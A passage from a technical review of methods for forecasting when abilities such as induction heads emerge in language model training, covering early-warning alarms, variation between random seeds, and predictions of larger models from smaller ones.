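In the ten blocked runs without repetition, no first-layer head put more than 6.1% of its attention on the previous token. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway and cause false alarms. It didn't form, because the current token was all the model needed, and looking one token back helps in this language only when text repeats.

Ordinary text isn't like that, since the word before the current one often helps to predict the next. Howe therefore built a trap language, in which the previous token selects between two sets of probabilities for the next token. A previous-token head is now useful whether or not anything repeats. (This was the third attempt. The first version was too hard to learn, so the head had no reason to form, and in the second the model was so busy with other patterns that induction didn't form within the planned training.)

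The alarm failed, as Howe had predicted before the test. It went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had detected a real head, but that head was serving a different purpose.

Howe's revised alarm goes off only if the previous-token head has formed and, at the same evaluation, the model is beginning to show a copy advantage. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the trap language or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In the ten trap-language runs that could make the transition, the time of the alarm had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the time of onset, and the alarm came a median of 1,900 steps earlier.

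The joint condition works because the head and the early copying have different causes. The trap language rewards the head but not copying, which only repetition rewards. Howe also rejects early copying as an alarm on its own, because it went off briefly and too soon in two of the ten runs that could succeed. By Howe's definition, these alarms were premature rather than false, since both runs later made the transition.

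The reason the joint alarm gives such good timing is less clear. The alarm goes off when the later of its two conditions is met. In the main language, the later condition is probably the previous-token head. In the trap language, that head can form thousands of steps before induction does, so the later condition is probably early copying. Yet early copying did not help predict the timing in the main language. Howe doesn't resolve this, and I would not count on a perfect ranking in a third language.

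A simpler alarm, triggered by the first rise of the induction score (the attention of the future induction head), also did well in the trap language, with a rank correlation of 0.988 and no false alarms. Its lead was 550 steps, much shorter than 1,900, but it responds to the induction head directly, so a previous-token head that serves another purpose can't set it off.

### Why the offset became a proportion

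The fixed lead of 975 steps held for a wider model and a new language, so Howe tried to find out what sets it. Halving the learning rate made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The lead is therefore not a fixed amount of movement through weight space, since then only halving the learning rate would have lengthened it, to roughly double. Nor is it a fixed number of training examples, since then the learning rate would have had no effect. At either setting, the frozen interval would typically end more than 1,000 steps before the onset.

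What stayed roughly constant was the ratio. Across 80 runs, including the trap language with its joint alarm, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to onset. Half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and all of them between 73.9% and 89.8%. Turning the median around gives

onset ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, the two rules give:

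| Rule | Earliest onset | Central forecast | Latest onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 5,825 | 5,975 | 6,125 |
| Proportional | 5,550 | 5,950 | 6,800 |

The central forecasts are nearly the same, which is why the fixed offset had looked so good. But the proportional interval is 1,250 steps wide, about four times as wide as the fixed-offset interval and not much narrower than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest onsets in the main runs. For a configuration that has been trained before, it therefore adds little to knowing when earlier runs made the transition. It becomes useful when a new learning rate or batch size makes those earlier onsets irrelevant.

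Howe found the ratio after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. Howe fixed the range at 1.11 to 1.36, then trained five new runs at an untried learning rate, and all five onsets fell inside it. The actual ratios were between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower range might have worked as well. Five hits in five are weak evidence about coverage, because a rule that is right only 55% of the time would get all five right in one test out of 20. The support from the 80 runs is also uneven, because 50 of them come from the main runs and the first two frozen tests, where the fixed offset did just as well.

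Howe describes the ratio as unexplained and suggests that other patterns in the data compete with induction for the gradient. The solved models offer a simpler partial explanation. In the toy model of sparse attention, slower training stretches every stage of the plateau by the same factor, so an internal quantity crosses any given threshold at a fixed fraction of the wait. Something similar may happen here, in which case the ratio of 1.19 depends on the chosen threshold as much as on the network, and setting the alarm at 20% attention instead of 10% would give a smaller ratio.

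This explanation also suggests that the ratio can stay constant only if training speed stays about the same from start to onset. Language model training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, and induction heads often form during or soon after it. Training would then be slower before the alarm than after it, and the ratio measured in steps would change.

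### How much the results support

Howe counts no false alarms for the joint condition in 33 blocked runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% at 95% confidence. But in most of those runs, even the simple alarm did not go off. Only the ten trap-language runs were a hard test of the joint condition, and for ten runs the upper limit is 26%.

Even those ten may be an easy test of its second half. A model trained without useful repetition gains nothing by copying, so its early copy advantage is unlikely to rise. A harder test would use data just short of the boundary that Aoyama and colleagues mapped for artificial text, where repetition is present but slightly too rare or unreliable to produce the transition. If models trained on such data start to copy and then stall, the joint alarm could go off in runs that never make the transition. The arithmetic runs in Howe's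 grokking benchmark caused this kind of failure.

The onsets in the main runs differed by a factor of only 1.31, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had set for the experiment to count. The high correlation is impressive because runs this close together are hard to rank, but the test provides little evidence about configurations where onsets vary widely between seeds.

Howe registered the predictions in his own public code repository, not with an independent registry. Readers can check the order of the commits but have to trust that the history is complete. In the work's favor, Howe reports many failures, including wrong predictions about the precursor and two experiments that broke the original rule. The runs and code are public and the models are tiny, so an independent replication would take very little work or compute.

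*The Kinetics of Training* (2026), another preprint from the same month, provides some outside support. It also predicts the onset of induction from an earlier attention head, with constants fixed before any measurements on the held-out models. One version uses a single attention score from step 512, 0.36% of the way through training, and succeeded in all six cases with a median error of 12.8%. Predictions from 200 randomly chosen heads had an average error of 42.5%, no better than guessing, compared with 8.7% for the real precursor. A direct test of whether the precursor causes the transition was inconclusive, because other heads could take over its role.

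### The order in public models

Howe also found that the previous-token head forms first in five Pythia models, language models with 70 to 410 million parameters that others had trained on real text. After 1.07 billion tokens, the strongest previous-token head had a score of 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the copy advantage was 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. The previous-token score gave an earlier alarm than the best loss threshold in four of the five models, though the loss gave more warning than Howe had predicted.

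The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Model | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copy advantage (nats) | First checkpoint past the onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

Aoyama and colleagues had left out the OLMo family because its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, seemed likely to come after the transition. But by Howe's criterion, the transition had not happened even at 8 billion tokens.

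Xu places previous-token heads much later in an OLMo model's training, at 117 billion tokens, but that is when the model had 30 of them, so the result doesn't contradict this order.

These checkpoints establish the order, but we can't use them to test forecasts for single runs. All five Pythia models share the same batch size and context length, and all five pass the onset at the same checkpoint, so there are no visible differences in timing for an alarm to predict. The gaps between checkpoints are also too long to test the ratio of 1.19. In OLMo 2, the onset could have come at any point between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

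Howe's complaint that public suites have only one run per configuration is slightly too strong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, making ten runs per size. But it has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, which is when induction heads form. If the onsets varied by a factor of 1.31, as in Howe's main runs, all ten onsets for a given size could fall in that gap.

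An older set of models looks more suitable. Stanford CRFM (2021), a research center for large general-purpose models, trained five small and five medium GPT-2 models with different seeds. According to the documentation of Propulsion's *Mistral*, the code used for these runs, checkpoints were saved every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000. If the onset came near step 1,000, an alarm at 84% of the wait would come about three checkpoints earlier. Five seeds per size is a small sample, but the chance of ranking five runs correctly by luck is 1 in 120. These runs would allow a first test of Howe's rule on natural text with little compute.

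### What another capability would require

A laboratory would need to know a precursor before it could repeat this for another capability. Researchers had already worked out the circuit for induction heads, but nobody has done so for most capabilities that worry people. A laboratory could use Howe's method to score a proposed precursor, but not to find one.

Function-vector heads are a possible next case. They represent the task that a few examples in the prompt have in common, such as translating each word into French. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in Pythia models they appear around step 16,000, compared with about step 1,000 for induction heads, and argues that they develop out of induction heads. Induction heads are therefore a candidate precursor, but probably an unreliable predictor. They are useful in their own right, like the previous-token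 head in the trap language, so they would form even in a model that never develops function-vector heads. Function-vector heads also strengthen gradually, so there may be no sharp onset to predict.

The laboratory would also need runs in which the capability can't form, including some in which the precursor is useful for another reason. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence, takes 59 blocked runs with no alarms. Repetition is easy to remove from a synthetic language, but removing everything that rewards, say, multi-step planning from a web-scale dataset would be much harder and might damage many other abilities.

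The successful runs are also expensive. *Pythia* (2023) decided against multiple seeds because 25 of them would have cost about $10 million in compute. A developer of the largest models normally has one run and no blocked counterpart, so it would have to calibrate on small models and assume that the ratio of alarm to onset carries over. Howe lists as an open question whether the ratio depends on the architecture or the capability.

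Saving enough checkpoints is the easiest requirement to meet. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the smallest Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000, because the public checkpoints were too sparse to follow induction heads as they formed. An alarm doesn't require saved weights, because the training program can record the attention score and the copy advantage during the run if someone has chosen both measures beforehand.

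## How much the timing varies between runs

Runs that differ only in their random seed make the transition at different times. In Howe's 30 induction runs, the latest onset was 1.31 times the earliest, and the waits in Sahasrabudhe's task varied more widely. This spread limits the accuracy of any forecast made from the configuration alone.

### The spread from a random start

In several of the solved models, the network leaves the plateau when a small component of its weights has grown exponentially. Let *x*₀ be the size of that component at the start, λ its growth rate, and *x*_c the size at which the ability appears. The onset is then

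*t* = (1/λ) ln(*x*_c / |*x*₀|)

Suppose the seed draws *x*₀ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Writing *x*₀ as *s* times a standard normal number *z* gives

*t* = (1/λ) [ln(*x*_c/*s*) − ln|*z*|]

The term −ln|*z*| has a mean of 0.635 and a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11. The mean onset is therefore (1/λ)(ln(*x*_c/*s*) + 0.635), and the standard deviation is 1.11/λ whatever *s* is. Smaller initial weights delay all the runs by the same number of steps, so the spread shrinks relative to the wait:

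| | *x*_c/*s* = 10 | *x*_c/*s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean onset | 2.94/λ | 7.54/λ |
| Standard deviation | 1.11/λ | 1.11/λ |
| Standard deviation relative to the mean | 38% | 15% |
| Middle 90% of runs | 1.63/λ to 5.07/λ | 6.23/λ to 9.68/λ |

The distribution of transition times has a longer tail on the late side. A component that happens to start very close to zero can delay the transition by a lot, but no starting value can bring it forward by as much.

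The calculation leaves out several things that matter in real training:

- **Noise.** Random errors in the gradient keep pushing the component around after the start. If these pushes have constant strength, they act like an addition to *x*₀, which makes the average onset earlier but leaves the standard deviation at about 1.11/λ.
- **Differences in growth rate.** If λ itself varies by 10% between seeds, that adds roughly another 10% of relative spread.
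- **Several candidates.** Suppose any of 16 attention heads could develop the needed pattern, each from its own random start, and the fastest one sets the onset. The average onset then comes about 1.3/λ earlier, and the standard deviation falls to about a fifth. This might be why Howe's onsets were so close together.
- **Growth that isn't exponential.** If the component grows in proportion to its square, the onset is proportional to 1/|*x*₀|, and the middle 90% of runs span a factor of about 31.

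So the figure of 1.11/λ is a reference point, and the actual spread has to come from repeated runs.

### Random onsets in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured onsets in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token. They count a model as having the capability if that token is its most probable prediction at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. They estimate the onset as the midpoint between the first checkpoint with a correct prediction and the checkpoint before it. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the estimate is accurate to about 500 steps.

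One of the prompts contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. Runs of the same size learned to do this at widely scattered points in training. Some of the small models never learned it, while all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average. (Leaving the failed runs out of such an average makes the small models look faster than they are, because the missing runs would have had the longest waits.)

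Baherwani and colleagues found the same general pattern for three other prompts: repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people received something. Models with around 124 million parameters or fewer often still could not do the last of these when training ended.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints, so the abruptness does not come only from scoring just the top prediction. To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after the onset. They ran the prompt through the earlier model but replaced one head's attention pattern with the later model's. The information passing through the head still came from the earlier model's activations, and they changed no weights. They repeated this for every head, picked the 16 that raised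 the probability of the correct token most, and replaced all 16 patterns together. The earlier model then recovered most of the later model's performance.

This is good evidence that the other components the capability needs were largely in place and that the attention patterns were the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about how the capability works in general, because the heads were chosen by their effect on the same prompt. For the copying task in the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts shared an average of six of their 16 heads, and only two in one seed, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The experiment also can't give advance warning, because it uses attention patterns from a checkpoint that doesn't exist yet when the forecast is due.

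The scatter between seeds probably overstates how much a capability's timing varies. Baherwani and colleagues report that, within one model, different prompts for the same task have different onsets. They used single prompts because mixing them would have blurred the jump. Part of the scatter may therefore reflect which prompts each model gets right first, and an average over hundreds of prompts should vary less.

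They attribute the variation to the random initial weights. But each seed also changes the data, as van der Wal and colleagues explain in their description of these runs. The training program shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves differ between seeds, as well as their order. These 50 runs therefore can't show how much of the scatter comes from the weights and how much from the data.

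### Why size matters for some onsets and not for others

Baherwani and colleagues found earlier onsets in larger models, but Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form. Induction heads copy strings, so the two results seem to conflict.

But they measure different events. The onset in the batch-and-context law is the point where the best head's attention, averaged over a random sequence, starts to rise. The model may still give the correct token a low rank at that point. To pass Baherwani and colleagues' test, it has to rank that token above every other token in the vocabulary, including those that ordinary text statistics favor. Aoyama and colleagues saw a smaller version of this gap in their runs, where the rank of the correct token improved before the accuracy did.

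The results for the simplest prompt fit this explanation. When the model only had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, the textbook case of induction, even small models succeeded fairly early. The strong dependence on size appeared for longer or more complicated patterns, which probably need several heads to work together.

The two studies also don't rule out a modest effect of model size on when the induction heads themselves form. From 14 to 410 million parameters, the onset could shift up to about 35% earlier or 50% later and still be within the uncertainty of the batch-and-context law. The public checkpoints are too far apart to show such a shift clearly.

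Most likely, induction heads begin to form at about the same step in all these models, but smaller models take longer to learn to use them on a given prompt, and the time they take varies more. One could check this by measuring both the prefix-matching score and the success on each prompt in the same 50 runs. If this explanation is right, the score will rise at nearly the same checkpoint in every run, even in the small models that never pass the copying test.

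Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was very similar across seeds, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Two peaks instead of one average

When some training runs never acquire an ability, runs differ in their final results as well as in their timing. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, far more than usual. At many sizes, the final scores formed two groups, one from models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one from models that had not.

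When runs either succeed or fail, the average score hides what happens in single runs. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average rises from 36% to 54%, although no run scores near either number, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A laboratory that trains one model per size may see a sudden breakthrough, a gradual improvement or a decline, depending on its random seeds.

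In the addition task, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. However, runs above 20% first appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. With only one run per size, researchers would usually miss these successes in smaller models and overestimate the minimum size for the ability.

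In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the average score fell and then rose as the networks became wider, even though the successful runs improved throughout. The average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Extrapolating to other sizes therefore requires separate forecasts for the chance of success and the score of a successful run.

The split may not be visible in the overall training loss. In the experiments that combined news text with multiple-choice questions, the distribution of training losses across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, while the losses on the exam questions fell into separate groups.

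Final scores can form two groups even if every run would eventually succeed, because training may stop before some runs make the transition. In the simple calculation with *x*_c/*s* = 10, about 62% of runs will have made the transition if training stops at 3/λ, and 85% if it continues to 4/λ.

Zhao and colleagues trained their models until performance on the training lengths had converged. This makes the explanation less likely for the addition task but doesn't exclude it, because in grokking, models can generalize long after training performance converges. Their grammar experiment gives better evidence of a lasting split between runs. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fit two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which is correct English, or move the first auxiliary in the sentence. With six layers, most runs applied the correct rule every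 time, and some applied the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models mostly clustered around 70%. To distinguish a run that has settled on a rival rule from one that is still on a plateau, a forecaster has to look at the errors or train the failed runs for longer.

### Training as moves between hidden states

Some runs may be slow because they take a different path through training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, describe these paths with a hidden Markov model. They measure 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their norm and variance, so the method needs no knowledge of the task. The model assigns each checkpoint to one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical values of these statistics, and assumes that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

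Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 with 40 random seeds. Some runs generalized thousands of epochs before others (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The runs also took different paths. The fastest went directly from the initial state to the final one, with the weight norm dropping by 1.68 standard deviations. Slower runs passed through one or two additional states, after a drop of either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs succeed without entering it and runs that spend longer in it tend to succeed later.

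They note that this isn't forecasting. They calculate the share of time spent in each state from the whole run, and a run that spends a long time in an early state will almost by definition succeed late. Forecasting with the method would require assigning states during the run and testing whether entering a detour predicts the remaining wait.

Hu and colleagues also found that the spread depends heavily on the network's architecture. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed a single path, but the paths began to vary when the researchers removed batch normalization and residual connections, two components that stabilize training. Adding normalization layers to the networks that grok made their paths vary less and greatly shortened the grokking delay. A margin of error measured with one architecture can therefore be much too wide or too narrow for another.

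Van der Wal and colleagues fitted the same kind of model, with five states, to the 50 Pythia runs. The table gives the average step of each move to the next state and its variation across seeds for three of the sizes:

| Parameters | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
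| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

At the two smaller sizes, the timing of the later moves between states varies by only a few percent, far less than the timing of when single abilities appear. But the states describe the weights and may have little to do with the model's abilities. All the runs also share one learning-rate schedule, which could by itself synchronize the weight statistics. At 410 million parameters the timing varies widely, even though the table leaves out two outlier seeds.

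Those two seeds had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with poor scores. They left the usual path long before their accuracy suffered, so the states might provide an early warning of an unstable run. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably. Even the good fits to complete runs use only ten seeds and depend mostly on the two outliers.

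### What an early checkpoint can and can't settle

Some of the variation between runs is already present in an early checkpoint, for example as a head that happens to start close to the right pattern. The rest depends on what happens afterward, mainly on the order of the remaining data. Better probes can reduce only the part that is already in the checkpoint. (Strictly speaking, the seed fixes the future order too, but the only known way to work out its effect is to train the model.)

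One can measure the two parts by branching:

1. Train several parent runs with different seeds and save each one at the same step, before the transition.
2. From each saved state, continue training several times, each time with a new order of the remaining data.
3. Record the onset in every branch.

A perfect reading of the checkpoint would remove the variance among the parents' true average onsets, but not the variance among branches of one parent. If the onsets have a total standard deviation of 500 steps and the branches of one parent have a standard deviation of 300, the checkpoint accounts for 64% of the variance (1 − 300²/500²). Even the best possible forecast from that checkpoint would have a typical error of 300 steps.

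Ten parents with five branches each would estimate the standard deviation within parents to about 11%, but the standard deviation between parents only to about 24% at best. Each parent's average also varies by chance because it comes from only five branches, so estimating the variance between parents requires subtracting a fifth of the within-parent variance from the variance of the averages. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) applies a similar correction when it divides variance among runs, checkpoints and repeated branches.

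Repeating the experiment at later steps would show when the onset time becomes largely fixed, which the simple calculation suggests happens early. The random pushes after a checkpoint have the same combined effect as one extra push of typical size *n* at that checkpoint. Once the growing component is ten times as large as *n*, later noise shifts the onset by only about 0.1/λ, compared with a spread of 1.11/λ at the start. A component that begins at about size *n* reaches ten times that size after 2.3/λ, less than a third of the wait in the example with *x*_c/*s* = 1,000.

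Real training may be less orderly. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the effect of a tiny disturbance depended strongly on the checkpoint. The disturbed and undisturbed copies made updates that agreed to within 4% at a stable checkpoint but were almost unrelated at a sensitive one. Disturbing the optimizer's memory of past gradients had effects similar to disturbing the weights, so the weights alone don't reveal how sensitive a checkpoint is.

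Branches must therefore start from the complete training state. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) restores both the weights and the optimizer state without a new warm-up, then reorders the remaining data in blocks so that the branches have seen the same text whenever they are tested. Otherwise, some branches might see more useful examples before the onset, and the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the data's order from the effect of its content. Running one branch twice with identical settings also helps, since any difference between the copies comes from the hardware or software.

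Branching doesn't separate the effects of the initial weights from those of the data that the parent run saw before the checkpoint. Training a model with each combination of several initializations and several data orders does. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a small version of this design, in which one rerun shares only its initialization with a reference model and another shares only its data order. According to Zhao and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found that initialization and data order contributed about equally to differences in performance, but that result doesn't concern onset times.

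Howe's induction runs would be a good place to start, because the models are tiny and the transition comes early. Howe's alarm predicted the onset with a margin of 150 steps on either side. If the onset still varies by that much between branches that start at the alarm, no better analysis of the checkpoint can narrow the margin. If it varies by only 30 steps, the checkpoint contains information about the onset that the alarm doesn't use.

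## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Developers can rarely afford to train a large model several times to see how much its transitions vary, but they can train many small models first. The loss of a large model is fairly easy to forecast this way because it follows a scaling law, a smooth curve along which the loss falls as the model, the data and the compute grow. (Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP.)

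Abilities are harder to forecast. Suppose every model below a certain size scores about 25% on an exam with four options per question. A curve through these scores is flat, so it doesn't show where scores will begin to rise, or whether they will. This is why *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* concludes that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. To do better, a forecaster needs a quantity that differs between the small models even while their scores are about the same.

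### The coding forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast across model sizes is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

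The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) over the problems falls as a power of the compute *C*:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*)

If *k* were 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the average. A model that typically solves a problem in 1.8% of its attempts, for which −ln(pass rate) is 4, would improve to about 13%.

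OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information available before it started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult they were for smaller models. It published a plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reports that its forecasts for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't give figures for the size of the errors.

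This was a real forecast over a very large gap in compute, but it covered only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI restricted the fit this way because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite. The restriction excludes abilities that the smaller models never showed, for which a warning would be most useful.

OpenAI also found it hard to predict performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Among smaller models, performance fell as size increased. Extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

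Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on public models. They gave 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, to checkpoints of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the law to all checkpoints below a compute limit, predicted the largest model's pass rate at the end of training, then raised the limit and repeated the test.

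With one attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. That fraction rose to about a thirtieth when a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded. Other forecasters therefore can't count on matching OpenAI's thousandfold gap. Even the good single-attempt forecasts had an error of about 10% in −ln(pass rate). If a model's true pass rate is 2%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 1.4% or 3.0%.

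Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. The fitted constants hardly changed even when they used models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and forecasting a model's pass rate before training it would require predicting that probability first.

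### Counting rare successes

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure such rates with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until it has been right *r* times, and its estimated success rate is *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and cap the number of attempts at a large value, such as 100,000.

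Take a question that a model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts:

- **An ordinary test.** If the model gets one attempt at each of 100 such questions, it scores zero 99% of the time.
- **One success.** PassUntil with *r* = 1 takes 10,000 attempts on average. The limit of 100,000 attempts is enough for nearly every question at this rate, but at one success in 100,000, the method would record a zero 37% of the time.
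- **Precision.** The first success comes between attempt 500 and attempt 30,000 in 90% of cases, so the estimate can be anywhere from a third of the true rate to 20 times the true rate. Reducing the standard error to about 10% takes 100 successes, or a million attempts.

Averaging over many questions reduces this scatter but doesn't remove a bias in the estimate. A few lucky early successes produce very high values of 1/*K*, so with *r* = 1 the average of 1/*K* is about nine times the true rate in this example. With *r* = 2 the estimate is still about twice the true rate. The formula (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) is unbiased for *r* of 2 or more. Because the bias depends on the success rate, it affects small and large models differently and could bend the curve a forecaster wants to extrapolate.

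To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assume that the success rate depends on the number of parameters *N* as

success rate = e^(−*cN*^(−α))

This is nearly the same as OpenAI's law, with model size in place of compute. It makes ln(−ln(success rate)) a straight line when plotted against ln *N*. They trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and general text, and used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict one with 2.4 billion:

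| Test | Training data | Actual rate | Forecast from one curve for the whole test | Forecast from one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In Emoji Movie, the model names a film from a string of emoji. The paper's headline deviation of 0.05% is in the first row of the last column. The other three forecasts in that column are off by 2%, 3% and 19%, and a single curve for the whole test is off by 9% to 21%.

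These errors are small, but the target model was not much larger than the models used to predict it. Hu and colleagues trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the target model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the small improvements it is meant to detect.

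Even with this finer measurement, some abilities did not follow the law. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the success rate accelerated as the models grew, so a straight line fitted to the small models' results would underestimate the large models' success rate. The other three had gaps in the data because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

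Hu and colleagues prove that if a task has several steps that must all go right, the curve should bend the opposite way from the observed acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits the model. They suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model contains several circuits that can solve the task, and its success depends mainly on the best one. A circuit that improves quickly with model size but is still useless in small models doesn't affect their scores. They call their test of this idea superficial, since it only shows that a formula with two circuits fits the curves. If the idea is right, sampling more from small models won't help with prediction, because their rare successes come from a different circuit than the one that matters most in larger models.

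### Finetuning models that still fail

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, change the small models instead of measuring them more finely. Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A model that fails a test when it sees only a few solved examples in its prompt may pass after finetuning on thousands. The more examples it gets, the weaker the original model can be. Snell and colleagues use this to work backward to the case without finetuning:

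1. Take checkpoints of a small model that still scores at chance, and record the pre-training loss *L* of each.
2. Finetune every checkpoint on several different amounts of task data, and measure its accuracy.
3. For each number of finetuning examples *D*, find the loss *E* at which accuracy starts to rise. The model for this is a flat line followed by a slope, accuracy = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*.
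4. Describe how *E* changes with *D* by the formula *E* = *k*(ln *D*)^α + *C*, then reduce *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

In practice, they fit the constants in steps 3 and 4 together. As an invented example with α = 1, suppose accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.30 with 6,400 finetuning examples, 2.20 with 800 and 2.10 with 100. Every eightfold cut in the data lowers the required loss by 0.10. With five examples, the formula gives a loss of 1.96, which is the forecast for an ordinary prompt.

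Snell and colleagues fitted the method to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with 3 billion parameters. They then compared the forecasts with the onset in the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true onset, which was their criterion for success. To find out how early the method works, they removed the later checkpoints from the fit. The forecasts still succeeded from checkpoints with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability on GSM8K and on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. On a test of common sense and a test of grammar, the checkpoints needed about half the compute. (On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed.)

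A fourfold lead is much smaller than OpenAI's thousandfold one, but the problem is harder because these checkpoints were at or very near chance, whereas OpenAI's small models already succeeded sometimes.

An error of 0.1 nats also corresponds to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a difficult coding test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats lower. By their conversion, that means a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), more than four times as large. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check the forecast against.

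The tests also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because all four abilities do appear in the larger models. Measuring one would require the equivalent of a blocked run: a task on which larger models keep failing, to see whether the method still predicts an onset. Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the onset. It could speed up a transition inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there. They expect finetuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents, and those tasks matter more to a forecaster than grammar.

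### Replacing size with loss or with other scores

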